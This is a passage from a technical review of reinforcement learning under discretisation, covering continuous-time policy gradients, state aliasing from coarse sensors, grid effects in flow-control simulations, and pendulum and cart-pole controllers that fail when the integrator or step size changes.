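If all intervals have the same length, the correction multiplies every return by the same number, so it cannot change which policy is best. It matters when the intervals vary. Suppose the discount cuts the weight of a reward one second away to a quarter, as in their experiment, and a communication fault delays the next observation by a second. The reward after the fault then has full weight in the usual return and a quarter of that weight in the corrected one.

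They compared the two returns on a simulated servo motor with irregular intervals that averaged about 40, 80 or 120 ms, and ran each setting 100 times. After tuning, the corrected return never did worse than the other, and its advantage grew as the intervals got longer.

### A policy gradient for deterministic policies

DAU can train a deterministic policy, but its theory starts from discrete decisions and assumes motion without random disturbances. Cheng, Guo and Zhang (2025), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Time and State*, begin with continuous time and allow disturbances. For a policy π with adjustable parameters φ, they show that the expected return J changes with the parameters as

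∂J/∂φ = E ∫ exp(−βt)·(∂π/∂φ)ᵀ·(∂q/∂a) dt

where E denotes the average over episodes, and the slope ∂q/∂a is taken at the policy's own action. That slope gives the direction in which the action should change at each moment, and ∂π/∂φ translates it into a change of parameters. The control interval does not appear, so nothing in the formula vanishes or blows up as Δ shrinks.

Their algorithm, CT-DDPG, repeats three steps. It runs the policy with a little random noise added to each action and stores what happens. It then draws sequences of L consecutive decisions from the stored data and trains V and q so that both sides of the following equation match:

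V(s₀) = Σ exp(−βkΔ)·(r_k − q_k)·Δ + exp(−βLΔ)·V(s_L)

The sum runs from k = 0 to L − 1. Subtracting q_k removes the stored action's advantage or disadvantage relative to the action the current policy would have taken, so the algorithm can learn from old data over several decisions at a time. Finally, the algorithm adjusts the policy to raise q.

The sequence length L matters when the motion is noisy. With L = 1, the algorithm is nearly the same as DAU, and Cheng and colleagues prove that the variance of its updates grows as 1/Δ while the average update stays the same size. If the sequence covers a fixed amount of time, so that L grows as Δ shrinks, the variance stays bounded.

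They first tested this on a simple linear problem. At Δ = 0.001 s, Jia and Zhou's method learned faster because it could use the known form of the solution. At 0.00001 s it performed worse, while CT-DDPG with L = 100 was more robust. They then used four Gymnasium tasks, including the pendulum and Half-Cheetah. DDPG and SAC performed reasonably well in the standard versions but much worse when the time step was shorter and the disturbances were stronger. CT-DDPG did best in most settings, though the version with L = 1 learned more slowly under the harder conditions.

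The robot results are stronger evidence that the method works than that its explanation is correct. The harder settings combined short steps with strong disturbances, so the effect of each alone is unknown. The theorem also needs L to grow as the interval shrinks, but the sequences contained 2 to 10 decisions. CT-DDPG adds independent noise to each action, and this noise still cancels out at very short intervals, as in Park and colleagues' example. If the policy never comes near the reward as a result, a better estimate of q does not help.

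Training a deterministic policy directly avoids one error that random actions introduce. Theories of stochastic policies in continuous time often replace the random actions with their average effect on the motion, whereas a real controller draws an action, holds it for an interval Δ and then draws another. Jia, Ouyang and Zhang (2025), in *Accuracy of Discretely Sampled Stochastic Policies in Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning*, prove that, for sufficiently smooth systems, this difference biases the expected return by an amount proportional to Δ.

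When the point moves in random directions, its two velocities average to zero, so the averaged model leaves it at the start. The real point ends at a mean squared distance of 4/N, or 2Δ, from the start. The averaged model therefore biases a reward that depends on squared distance by an amount proportional to Δ. At short intervals, the random moves largely cancel, which ruins exploration but makes the averaged model accurate.

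Developers often train a stochastic policy and then run it deterministically by always using the average action. When the interval between decisions is short, removing the randomness changes little if the motion depends linearly on the action, but limits on the motor can break that linearity. Suppose a pendulum policy's average output is 2, the maximum torque, and training adds random noise to it. The simulator reduces any draw above 2 to 2 but leaves the lower draws unchanged, so the average torque is less than 2 during training and rises to 2 when the noise is removed.

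### Trained at irregular intervals, run at regular ones

Nguyen proposes another way to keep the actions distinguishable. Standard algorithms set V to the highest Q. In continuous time this achieves nothing, because Q has collapsed to V. Nguyen treats q as a velocity and moves V by a small amount in its direction:

V_new(s) = V(s) + τ·max q(s, a)

The maximum is over actions, and τ is a step size for the algorithm, separate from the control interval. A single network learns the sum V + q. Because q is not multiplied by Δ, the differences between actions do not shrink as Δ does.

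However, estimating q requires dividing the change in V by the interval's length, which magnifies errors when the interval is short. Nguyen's convergence theorem therefore requires τ to shrink faster than the interval, so shorter intervals need many more updates.

Nguyen used this rule to build CT-SAC, a version of SAC, and CT-TD3, a version of TD3. TD3 refines DDPG and also learns a deterministic policy. Nguyen trained all policies in simulators whose control interval changed from one decision to the next. For the robot Cheetah, the interval ranged from 2 to 30 ms, with about nine in ten intervals at the short end, and the physics step stayed at 2 ms. Nguyen then ran the trained policies at regular intervals. The table gives the mean returns over 12 training runs.

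| Robot | SAC | CT-SAC | TD3 | CT-TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 456 | 605 | 404 | 513 |
| Walker | 403 | 610 | 509 | 512 |
| Humanoid | 77 | 405 | 2 | 357 |
| Quadruped | 328 | 530 | 326 | 284 |

CT-SAC beat SAC on all four robots by a wide margin. The evidence for the deterministic version, CT-TD3, is weaker. It did much better than TD3 on the humanoid, where TD3 learned almost nothing, and clearly better on Cheetah. But it only matched TD3 on Walker and did worse on the quadruped. At the irregular intervals used in training, the best-tuned CT-TD3 also scored lower than the best-tuned TD3 on Cheetah (706 against 730) and the quadruped (484 against 523).

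Multiplying SAC's rewards by the elapsed time did not improve it, which suggests that CT-SAC's gains come from its different way of learning values. Tallec and colleagues had a similar result with DDPG. The comparison does not include policies trained at regular intervals, so it does not show whether irregular training reduces performance on a robot that will always run at one rate.

### How fast a policy should decide

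In principle, more frequent decisions can't lower the best achievable return if the rewards cover the same periods of time. A policy that decides every 10 ms can copy one that decides every 20 ms by choosing each action twice. Faster decisions also allow earlier corrections. When the Gym pendulum starts to fall from upright and nothing corrects it, its small tilt grows by at most about 8% in 20 ms and 21% in 50 ms, but almost sevenfold in half a second.

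These numbers also show why robotics developers often accept slower decisions. Going from 20 ms to 2 ms would improve control of the pendulum very little, while the policy would need ten times as many decisions and its random actions would cancel out more completely. Park and colleagues note that the standard intervals of MuJoCo tasks range from 8 ms to 50 ms. On hardware, the computation also has to fit into the interval, and Farrahi and Mahmood had to use at least 40 ms for SAC on their real arm so that the learning updates would finish in time. De Asis and Sutton mention that short intervals also make successive states hard to tell apart. Rounded position readings make this worse because they give noisy velocities.

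A longer interval also restricts which simulation errors a policy can exploit. A policy that reverses a motor at every decision completes one vibration in 2Δ, so doubling Δ halves the highest frequency it can drive directly. Explicit Euler then amplifies that vibration at a quarter of the previous rate. The policy can still set off faster vibrations in a springy body or at a contact, so a longer interval does not remove the need for accurate physics.

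A trained policy can fail when it runs at a new decision rate, even if the simulator is exact. Suppose a policy sets a body's velocity directly, so that x' = u, and uses u = −50x. With decisions every 20 ms, the body reaches the target after one decision. At 10 ms, its distance from the target halves with each decision, which works just as well in practice. At 40 ms, the body jumps between x and −x forever, and at 60 ms its distance doubles with each decision.

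A policy that has to work at every interval from 20 to 60 ms without knowing which one applies must keep its gain below 2/0.06, or about 33 per second. At 20 ms, this limits it to removing at most two thirds of the error per decision. If the policy receives the coming interval as an extra input, it can use u = −x/Δ and reach the target in one decision, whatever the interval's length. Training with irregular intervals therefore favours low-gain policies unless the observation includes the interval.

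Policies that choose how long to repeat each action adjust their own decision rate. SAR repeats an action until the state moves more than a chosen radius from where the repetition began. In Park and colleagues' test on a cart that balances a pole, it learned to use a large radius at low speed and a small one at high speed, when a wrong action is more dangerous. When pushes became more frequent, the policy that chose durations shortened all of them as a precaution, while SAR's radius did not need to shrink. However, SAR's action depends on where the current repetition began as well as on the present state, so even without noise it is deterministic only if the observation includes that starting point and the action being held. The controller also checks the radius only when a new state arrives, so it detects up to one step late that the state has left the region, much as a physics engine detects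 a contact late. A different physics step can therefore change when the controller chooses its next action.

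## Coarse observations and coarse spatial grids

A shorter control interval makes a policy's observations more frequent but not more precise. A coarse sensor can produce the same observation in several states, and a deterministic policy must then take the same action in all of them.

### States that look the same

Suppose a robot stands in a corridor at −2, −1, 1 or 2 m, with the exit at 0. At each decision it moves one metre left or right, and walls stop it at both ends. Its sensor rounds the position to the nearest multiple of 3 m, so it reads −3 at −2 m and 3 at 2 m, but 0 at both −1 m and 1 m. When different states produce the same observation, this is called *state aliasing*.

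The robot should go right from −1 m and left from 1 m, but a deterministic policy without memory has to choose one direction for the reading 0. If it chooses right, a robot starting at 1 m moves to 2 m, reads 3, moves back to 1 m, reads 0, and repeats this loop forever. If it chooses left, a robot starting at −1 m gets stuck in the same way. Every such policy fails from at least two of the four starting positions.

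A random policy gets out. Let it choose left or right with equal probability when it reads 0, and move towards the centre otherwise. If E is the expected number of moves from 1 m, then

E = 1 + ½·(1 + E)

because half the time the first move reaches the exit, and otherwise the robot needs one more move to get back to where it started. This gives E = 3.

| Policy | From −1 m | From 1 m | From −2 m | From 2 m |
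|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact position | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Rounded, deterministic, no memory | 1 | never | 2 | never |
| Rounded, random, no memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Rounded, deterministic, with memory | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

If the policy goes right with probability p instead of ½, the expected number of moves from 1 m is (1 + p)/(1 − p), which is 19 at p = 0.9 and 199 at p = 0.99. Training a stochastic policy and then always using its most likely action can therefore turn a slow policy into one that never arrives.

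*Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) recounts that when a policy observes the full state, there is always an optimal policy that is deterministic and needs no memory. In *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) added stochastic policies to the search for cases where the agent observes the state only partly. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024) credits them with observing that stochastic policies can beat every deterministic policy without memory. In its own example, three states look alike, and the best policy picks one of two actions with probability of about 0.39. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* describes finding the best mixture as NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

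Memory removes the need for randomness in the corridor. The policy in the last row of the table goes right the first time it reads 0. If it then reads 3, it must be at 2 m. After it steps back to 1 m the sensor reads 0 again, but the policy has stored which side it came from and continues left. A controller can also keep a *belief state*, a probability for each possible state, and update it from its last action and the new observation. The belief here starts at one half each for −1 m and 1 m, and one move is enough to identify the position. Such a policy is deterministic in the sense used so far if its memory counts as part of the observation.

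Rounding observations to grid cells can also make a deterministic policy change its action abruptly at a cell border, so the earlier error bound for fixed policies does not apply.

Coarse observations don't give the policy a simulation error to exploit unless the simulator also computes the reward from the rounded values. For example, if the simulator rounds a robot arm's position to the nearest 10 mm before rewarding it for closeness to a target, an arm that stops 4 mm short can earn the full reward. A finer time step would not correct this error.

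### Velocity from rounded positions

The simplest useful memory is the previous reading, because two positions give a velocity. If a sensor rounds positions to the nearest multiple of q, each reading is wrong by at most q/2 and the difference between two readings by at most q. Dividing by the control interval gives a velocity error of up to

q/Δ

If positions are rounded to 1 mm, velocity computed from successive positions changes in steps of 0.1 m/s at an interval of 10 ms and 1 m/s at 1 ms. A body moving steadily at 0.05 m/s covers half a millimetre in 10 ms, so its measured velocity alternates between 0 and 0.1 m/s. At 1 ms, the measured velocity is zero for nineteen intervals and 1 m/s in the twentieth. A controller that brakes at 20 m/s² for each m/s of measured velocity would then do nothing most of the time and occasionally brake at 20 m/s², instead of braking steadily at 1 m/s².

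A longer interval reduces the rounding error but makes the velocity out of date. If the body accelerates at a rate a, the average velocity over the interval differs from the present velocity by ½aΔ. The two errors together are at most

q/Δ + ½·a·Δ

which is smallest at Δ = √(2q/a). For q = 1 mm and a = 10 m/s², the best interval is about 14 ms, and the error is at most 0.14 m/s. A controller can decide every millisecond and still calculate velocity from readings 14 ms apart, but it then has to remember fourteen earlier readings.

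Many simulators give the policy the exact simulated velocity. The policy can learn to react strongly to small changes in velocity, which can make a robot shake if it has to estimate its velocity. Rounding the simulated positions and calculating velocity from them would reveal this problem, but reducing the physics step would not, because the simulated sensor would still be exact.

### Navigation at two resolutions

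*Optimal navigation in two-dimensional flows* (Parfenyev, 2026) studied an agent that propels itself at a fixed speed while a current carries it along. The agent chooses its heading to reach a target as quickly as possible, but observes only which square cell it occupies. The simulator integrates the agent's exact position through the flow between decisions, so the cells limit the policy's information without making the motion coarser.

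Parfenyev compared two algorithms that store their results in tables. Q-learning estimates Q for each cell and heading and picks the heading with the highest Q. The actor-critic method learns a probability for each heading and a value V for each cell. During evaluation, the actor-critic method always took the most probable heading, so both methods produced deterministic policies. Parfenyev benchmarked them against the travel time from optimal-control theory, which uses full knowledge of the flow.

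The standard runs divided the area into 25 to 30 cells per side and allowed 8 headings. The finer runs used 40 to 50 cells and 12 headings. The table gives mean travel times for one of the two start-target pairs in each turbulent flow.

| Flow | Optimal control | Q-learning, standard | Q-learning, finer | Actor-critic, standard | Actor-critic, finer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady vortex | 1.97 | 2.17 | 2.15 | 2.19 | 2.16 |
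| Taylor–Green, steady | 12.2 | 13.0 | 13.1 | 13.1 | 12.2 |
| Turbulent, frozen in time | 0.82 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Turbulent, changing | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 1.17 | 1.39 |

The Taylor–Green flow is a checkerboard of vortices whose current is up to ten times as fast as the agent. In this flow, actor-critic reached the optimal-control time at higher resolution, but Q-learning did not improve. Both methods had the same information, so resolution cannot have been the only thing limiting Q-learning.

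The finer runs also let the agent decide more often, because Parfenyev tied the control interval to the cell size, and training lasted for 50% more episodes. Either of these changes, or the extra headings, could have helped actor-critic. The benchmark is also slightly loose, because it connects two points, whereas the learners start and finish anywhere in two small circles. A naive policy that always heads for the target reaches it in only about 30% of trials, but the average travel time in those trials is 11.1, less than the supposed optimum.

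In the turbulent flows, finer cells mostly brought no improvement or made travel slower. Parfenyev attributes this to learners settling on routes that are only locally best. Q-learning has to learn 7,200 values with 30 by 30 cells and 8 headings, but 30,000 with 50 by 50 cells and 12 headings, and 50% more episodes do not make up for the increase. In the changing flow, the best heading at a given place also depends on the time, which the agent does not observe, and smaller cells cannot remove this aliasing. None of these losses indicates exploitation, since the coarse cells introduced no faulty physics to exploit.

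### When the grid is part of the physics

A simulator for fluids has a second grid, on which it solves the equations of motion. Take a pattern w that a current of speed c carries along a line, and divide the line into cells of width d. A simple rule called upwind differencing updates cell i by

w_i,next = w_i − (c·h/d)·(w_i − w_{i−1})

Suppose the current crosses half a cell in one time step. A spike of height 1 in one cell then becomes two values of 0.5 in neighbouring cells, although the real spike would simply move along. The rule smears the pattern as if the fluid had an extra diffusion of strength

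½·c·d·(1 − c·h/d)

A finer grid reduces this diffusion, but a shorter time step increases it, because the bracket approaches 1 as h goes to zero. Trying to remove this discretisation artefact by refining only the time step would therefore make it worse.

The grid damps short waves most. With c = 1 m/s, cells of 0.1 m and a very short time step, a ripple 1 m long keeps about 15% of its height after one second, and a ripple 0.5 m long keeps about 0.1%. The modelled equation damps neither. A policy rewarded for calming the flow could therefore learn to break long waves into short ones, which the grid would damp faster. Halving the cell size would leave about 38% of the long ripple and 2% of the short one. Practical solvers use more accurate rules, but every grid has a smallest scale it can represent.

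The grid can also change the score when there is no policy. *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies* (2026) reports a preliminary calculation of flow past cylinders with no controller. The objective averaged 4.359 on a medium mesh and 3.909 on a fine one, a difference of 11.5%, while the fluctuations on each mesh were below 0.4%. The researchers moved the controller comparison to a slower, more viscous flow.

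A full test for exploitation therefore needs four runs: the controlled and the uncontrolled system, each on the coarse and on the fine grid. If the policy improves the return by more on the coarse grid than on the fine one, the coarse grid inflates the policy's benefit and not just the return overall. *Discovering Flow Separation Control Strategies in 3D Wings via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses all four runs for a wing, with a policy trained on the coarse grid. The test is thus feasible even for three-dimensional flow, since training takes most of the computing time.

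The policy's observations should stay the same across the four runs, or the test mixes two effects. *Robust optimal well control using an adaptive multi-grid reinforcement learning framework* (Dixit and ElSheikh, 2022) shows how to do this for a policy that controls the flow through wells in porous ground. The policy observes pressure and water content only at the wells. When the solver switches from, say, 64×64 cells to 32×32, a mapping converts the coarse results to the fine format before the policy receives them. The policy still receives values from the same wells, but they now carry the coarse solver's errors.

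### Excavation with coarser soil

Kadokawa, Tahara and Matsubara (2024), in *Progressive-Resolution Policy Distillation*, also kept the observations fixed. They trained policies to lift rocks out of soil with a bucket, in a simulator that builds soil and rocks from small boxes, with sides ranging from 70 mm at the coarsest resolution to 10 mm at the finest. The policy observes the positions of the rock and the bucket and whether there is a load on the bucket, but nothing about the individual soil particles.

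Each policy succeeded in more than 95% of attempts at its training resolution. When the researchers ran the policies at 10 mm, success fell steadily as the training resolution became coarser, with a drop of about 35% for the coarsest. They then tested the policies on a real robot arm with nine artificial rocks and three kinds of ground, in 540 trials per resolution.

| Box size in training | Computing time per simulated step | Success on the real robot |
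|---|---|---|
| 70 mm | 0.24 ms | 64.3% |
| 50 mm | 0.34 ms | 72.8% |
| 30 mm | 0.94 ms | 79.6% |
| 10 mm | 5.03 ms | 88.5% |

Success in the native simulator alone would not have revealed any problem with the 70 mm policy. The real trials and the 10 mm simulator gave the same ranking, which also supports using that simulator as the reference. The loss was much larger on the largest rock than on the smallest. On the smallest, the policies trained at 70 mm succeeded in 56 of 60 trials and those trained at 10 mm in 58. On the largest, the counts were 10 and 51, respectively.

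The drop is a positive simulation gap, but it does not by itself show exploitation. The policy may be exploiting the simulator with a movement that works only because large boxes wedge a rock in place. Or it may never have encountered the irregular shapes that small boxes can form, and so not have learned to lift them. Running the 10 mm policy at 70 mm would help separate these explanations. If it also succeeded there almost every time, the coarse task would be easier for any competent policy, and much of the gap would be due to the simulator. The published comparison changes the resolution of the soil and the rocks together, so refining only one of them would show which matters.

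Some errors remain at every box size. The simulated bucket touches only rocks and passes through soil without resistance, a simplification meant to represent a fork-shaped bucket. The researchers also varied the simulator's parameters at random during training. Without this variation, the real-world success rate fell to about 52%, even for a policy that finished training at 10 mm.

To reduce computing time, they start training at 70 mm and move to finer boxes in stages, each time the policy reaches a target success rate. A penalty keeps the new policy close to the old one while it adapts. This took about 90 minutes instead of 600 and reached 88.1% on the real robot, practically the same as training at 10 mm throughout. Training at finer resolutions could evidently correct whatever the policies had learned wrongly from the coarse boxes.

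### Flow controllers that survive a finer grid

A controller trained on a coarse grid can still work well on a finer one. In *CINOC*, Zanotta, Roy Sarkar and colleagues (2026) trained a controller on a 64×64 grid and ran it unchanged on a 512×512 grid. The task was to suppress chaos in the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a model of unstable flame fronts. Actuators at many fixed points push the field up or down, and one shared neural network sets each push from a local patch of the field. The target for the field's energy was zero. It was 11.43 without control, 0.83 with the controller on the coarse grid, and 0.15 with the controller on the fine grid.

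The controller thus performed better on the grid it was not trained on. This is evidence against exploitation, because a policy that relied heavily on the coarse grid's errors should have performed worse. The training method would not have prevented exploitation, because Zanotta and colleagues used gradients computed through the solver instead of ordinary reinforcement learning, and this method can find a solver's errors at least as directly.

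The test leaves some doubt because the researchers report a single uncontrolled energy, not one for each grid. The coarse grid may have made the task harder while also giving the policy something to exploit. The network's patches follow the solver's mesh, and its input includes slopes computed on that mesh, so the finer grid changed both the observations and the physics. A benefit from one change could have hidden a loss from the other.

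In *Drag Reduction in Flows Past 2D and 3D Circular Cylinders* (Chatzimanolakis, Weber and Koumoutsakos, 2023), the policy controls eight jets on the surface of a cylinder to reduce its drag. It observes the lift, the drag, and the pressure and rotation of the fluid at sixteen places on the surface. The surface measurements are each averaged over a ten-degree arc, so they depend little on the mesh. The smallest cells in training were a hundredth of the cylinder's diameter. The researchers halved this size for the final tests, after finding that even smaller cells changed the average drag by less than 2%.

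With the strongest jets, the policy reduced drag in the resolved flow by 18% to 35%, depending on the Reynolds number, which is higher for faster or less viscous flow. These reductions are far too large to be leftover grid error. With the weakest jets, the reduction at the highest Reynolds number was only 1%, which is within that error. Both the controlled and the uncontrolled drag come from the fine grid, so the test shows that the strong-jet policy works there. Finding out whether the policy gained anything extra from the coarse grid would also require the drag reduction in training conditions. If that reduction were 50%, the policy would be partly exploiting errors in the coarse grid but would still be useful.

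The researchers also tested the policy in three dimensions, which changes the physics more than any refinement of the mesh. It reduced drag by 14% to 18%, about half as much as in two dimensions at the same Reynolds numbers. Part of the difference may be because the three-dimensional runs were much shorter and began before the wake had developed. At the highest of these Reynolds numbers, drag started to rise again late in the run, when the policy weakened its jets in response to observations unlike those in its training.

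Parfenyev's navigation study suggests that coarse training is safe when the missing detail has little effect on the task. Agents were trained in a flow without eddies below a chosen size, then run in the full flow. When only small eddies were missing, the agents took nearly the same routes as those trained in the full flow. As larger eddies were removed from training, fewer agents reached the target. In this kind of turbulence, the large eddies carry most of the energy, and an agent can push through the small ones. The chaotic flame model is similar, since its small structures die out by themselves. A rock in a bucket is different, because a corner a few centimetres across can determine whether the rock stays in.

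The comparison measures how much coarse training reduces the policies' performance, not how much the smoothed flow overestimated it, so it cannot separate exploitation of simulation errors from missing information. The results with the heaviest smoothing are also erratic. In the frozen flow, Q-learning failed completely on one pair of start and target while actor-critic succeeded about half the time, and on the other pair the results were reversed.

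## Deterministic controllers moved to another integrator or step

Simulating a pendulum takes so little computing time that researchers can test one controller from many starting angles, at many step sizes and with several integrators. These tests reveal failures that a few runs would miss, including controllers that succeed from every sampled start in one simulator but never settle from some starts in another. Testing on this scale is hardly possible for turbulent flow.

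### One map applied repeatedly

Suppose a deterministic policy controls a deterministic simulator with time step h, and let F_h(s) be the state one step after s. An episode is the sequence s, F_h(s), F_h(F_h(s)) and so on. If the state ever returns exactly to an earlier value, the system repeats the same cycle of states, called a *periodic orbit*, because there is no randomness to disturb it. Changing the step or integrator changes the map F_h, which can create or remove periodic orbits.

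Take again a body whose velocity the policy sets directly, so that x' = u, with u = −Kx held for an interval Δ. Each decision gives

x_next = (1 − KΔ)·x

The body settles at the target only if KΔ is below 2. Above 2, the distance grows until the motor reaches its limit, and an orbit forms. With K = 50 per second, Δ = 60 ms and a top speed of 1 m/s, a body that starts 1 mm from the target moves to −2, 4, −8, 16 and −32 mm. The motor can move it at most 60 mm per decision, so it then alternates between 28 mm and −32 mm indefinitely. At Δ = 30 ms, the distance halves with each decision, so the body settles at the target.

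An on-off controller always moves the body towards the target at full speed U. Once the body is within UΔ of the target, it jumps back and forth between two positions that are UΔ apart. This distance is 60 mm at Δ = 60 ms and 6 mm at 6 ms. Shortening the interval Δ shrinks the oscillation in proportion but never removes it.

Both orbits come from holding the action, so an engine with perfect physics would produce them too. Integration error does not contribute, because both Euler rules are exact when the velocity is constant.

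### Five pendulum controllers in four simulators

Cyranka and colleagues studied what happens to trained controllers when the simulator changes. They trained a large neural network with TD3 in the native pendulum simulator, which uses semi-implicit Euler at 50 ms. They then derived simpler controllers from it. One was a network of 10 neurons that imitated the large one. Others were short formulas that an evolutionary search assembled from additions, multiplications and divisions. Imitation alone produced a formula with an average return of only −1,061, so they also tuned the constants to raise the return. They did this either by following the gradient or with CMA-ES, an evolutionary search method. They also tested a formula that Landajuela and colleagues had published in 2021:

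a = −7.08 sin θ − (13.39 sin θ + 3.12 ω)/cos θ + 0.27

The table gives average returns over 100 episodes in the native simulator and three others. The numbers in brackets are half the returns at 25 ms.

| Controller | Semi-implicit, 50 ms (native) | Explicit, 50 ms | Semi-implicit, 25 ms | Explicit, 25 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large network | −149 | −138 | −298 (−149) | −278 (−139) |
| 10-neuron network | −157 | −304 | −311 (−156) | −290 (−145) |
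| Published formula | −150 | −703 | −318 (−159) | −994 (−497) |
| Formula tuned with CMA-ES | −165 | −659 | −331 (−166) | −1,020 (−510) |
| Formula tuned by gradient | −207 | −604 | −431 (−216) | −910 (−455) |

Halving the semi-implicit step makes every controller's return about twice as negative, mostly because the return sums twice as many rewards, as in the earlier cart-pole example. The paper describes the published formula's change from −150 to −318 as a deterioration. Halving the new returns to correct for the extra rewards gives the large network exactly its score in the native simulator. It gives the formula −159, a loss of 9 points, which is about the sampling error of an average over 100 episodes with returns this variable.

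Halving is correct only if the episodes cover the same simulated time at both steps. Episodes nominally last a fixed number of steps, 200 for the pendulum and 500 for the cart-pole task. But the large network's cart-pole return at the finer step is 764, and the reward never exceeds 1 per step, so those episodes must have lasted more than 500 steps. The pendulum episodes were presumably lengthened too. Episode length hardly affects the return of a pendulum controller that brings the rod upright within a few seconds, because the later rewards are close to zero.

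The formulas still do worse under explicit Euler after the correction. At 50 ms, where no correction is needed, their returns are three to five times worse than in the native simulator. The large network does slightly better under explicit Euler than in its native simulator, perhaps because the energy that explicit Euler adds helps it swing the rod up. Under explicit Euler, the 10-neuron network fails from some starting states at 50 ms but loses no return at 25 ms.

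### An orbit that appears at finer steps

Cyranka and colleagues released the rod from rest at 100 random angles and let the published formula control it for six seconds. In the native simulator, all 100 runs approached the upright position. In other configurations, some runs ended in a repeating motion. The team then proved that, at several step sizes, this formula has periodic orbits in which the rod makes one full turn per period.

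| Physics step | Explicit Euler: steps per turn | Time per turn | Semi-implicit Euler: steps per turn | Time per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 28 | 1.40 s | none proved | – |
| 25 ms | 55 | 1.38 s | none proved | – |
| 10 ms | 166 | 1.66 s | 202 | 2.02 s |
| 5 ms | 358 | 1.79 s | 398 | 1.99 s |
| 2.5 ms | 721 | 1.80 s | 760 | 1.90 s |
| 1 ms | 1,839 | 1.84 s | 1,870 | 1.87 s |

As the step shrinks, the times per turn converge on about 1.85 s, some from above and others from below. This suggests that the endless rotation comes from applying the formula to the exact pendulum equations, and that the coarse native step suppresses it. Someone who saw only the native simulator would conclude that the formula works from every start.

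The formula is stable near the top, where it reduces to a ≈ −20.5θ − 3.1ω + 0.27 for small angles. At 50 ms, each step shrinks the rod's deviation from its resting point to about 73% of its previous size with semi-implicit Euler and 81% with explicit Euler. The rod rotates because it reaches the top too fast. Full braking torque can stop it if it crosses the top at up to about 1.56 radians per second. On the semi-implicit orbit at 10 ms, it crosses at about 1.7 radians per second, falls down the other side and comes round again. Whether the rod balances or rotates therefore depends on where it starts.

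Other formulas have orbits of a different kind. For one of the longer formulas, Cyranka and colleagues proved that explicit Euler produces rotating orbits that take about 1.35 s per turn at a step of 50 ms, 1.6 s at 25 ms and 2.2 s at 12.5 ms. These times show no sign of levelling off. Explicit Euler adds less energy as the step shrinks, so the rod may be passing the top more and more slowly. If so, the orbit would disappear at a small enough step. By contrast, the formula tuned by gradient has rotating orbits even in the native simulator. Its native return of −207 had a standard deviation of 183 points between episodes, about twice the large network's, which was reason to suspect a problem.

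### Searching for bad starts and proving orbits

An average over random starting states can miss a small region where the controller performs very badly. To find such regions, Cyranka and colleagues used CMA-ES to search for the starting state with the largest total penalty. If the resulting path looked periodic, they refined it with Newton's method and tried to prove that an exact periodic orbit lies nearby.

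A computer can represent only a finite number of states, so every bounded path of a deterministic simulator eventually repeats, even if exact arithmetic would produce no orbit. A repeating pattern on the screen therefore doesn't prove that an orbit exists in exact arithmetic, and the proof has to account for rounding errors. The vector X contains the states of the suspected orbit, and G(X) lists the differences between each state and the simulated successor of the state before it. The last state must lead back to the first, apart from full turns of the rod, so an orbit is a solution of G(X) = 0.

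Let X̄ be the numerical candidate and A an approximate inverse of the derivative of G there. The proof considers the map

T(X) = X − A·G(X)

If Y bounds the size of A·G(X̄), and T shrinks distances by at least a factor Z < 1 within a radius r of the candidate, then a true orbit exists if

Y/(1 − Z) ≤ r

It is the only one within that radius. The program calculates Y and Z in *interval arithmetic*, which replaces each number with lower and upper bounds that account for all rounding errors. Some proofs work only for a step size very close to the intended one, because the time per turn need not be a whole number of steps.

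For bad paths that do not repeat, the program simulates the whole episode using intervals. The intervals widen at every step, so one proof over 1,000 steps needed 163-bit numbers, about three times the usual precision. For the large cart-pole network, the intervals widened too fast to bound the penalty of such paths. That network's periodic orbits could still be proved, because G checks each step separately.

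### Failures that no integrator causes

Some of the bad starts would be bad under the exact equations too. For one formula, the search found a start with a return of −9,869.6 over 1,000 steps, or −π² per step, which is the reward for a rod hanging motionless straight down. Every term of the formula contains sin θ or ω, which are both zero in that state, so its output torque is zero. The published formula avoids this problem because it has a constant term of 0.27.

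An even shorter formula gets stuck at an angle:

a = −(1.074 ω cos θ + 3.064 sin θ)/0.482

At θ = 2.73, about 24 degrees from hanging, the formula gives a torque of −2.54, but the motor can deliver only −2. The motor then contributes −6 to the acceleration and gravity contributes +6, so the rod stays where it is. Small swings about this angle continue indefinitely because the torque remains at its limit, and the formula never swings the rod the other way to build up speed. The search found such a path in the native simulator, with a reward of about −7.5 per step for the full 50 seconds.

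Explicit Euler would hide this failure, because the energy it adds would eventually free a rod that starts slightly off the balance point.

### Cart-pole results

The table again gives average returns, with halved values in brackets. The small network here has 25 neurons.

| Controller | Explicit, 10 ms (native) | Semi-implicit, 10 ms | Explicit, 5 ms | Semi-implicit, 5 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
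| Large network | 383 | 381 | 764 (382) | 761 (380) |
| Small network | 333 | 273 | 684 (342) | 585 (293) |
| Formula | 334 | 220 | 632 (316) | 475 (237) |

After the correction, the large network's returns are nearly equal in all four simulators. The formula's return drops by a third when only the integrator changes.

The large network still performs very badly from some starts, which its average does not show. To search for such starts, Cyranka and colleagues removed the rule that ends an episode when the cart leaves the track, and added half the squared velocities of cart and pole to the penalty. In the native simulator, the large network kept good control even from the worst start they found. With semi-implicit Euler at 5 ms, they found a start from which its penalty reached about 396,000 over 2,000 steps. Such starts must be rare, since the returns in that configuration varied by only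 about 2% between random episodes. The small network did worse, with a penalty of about 2.7 million from one start after they changed only the integrator.

They also proved periodic orbits for the large network, but these are harmless. The pole stays nearly upright and wobbles by 3.0 to 3.5 degrees, with a period of about 0.7 s. The wobble is mostly a property of the network. Halving the step only reduced it from 3.5 to 3.3 degrees under explicit Euler and left it at 3.0 under semi-implicit Euler. If it came from holding actions, as with the on-off controller, it should have roughly halved.

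Cyranka and colleagues suggest that controllers with more parameters are more robust. The order of the three controller types fits this in both tasks, but the evidence is limited. They used one large network per task, the best checkpoint of its training run, and made the smaller controllers by imitating it, with or without further tuning. The imitation, rather than their size, may have made the smaller controllers fragile, so small controllers trained from scratch could behave differently.

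### Fragility or exploitation

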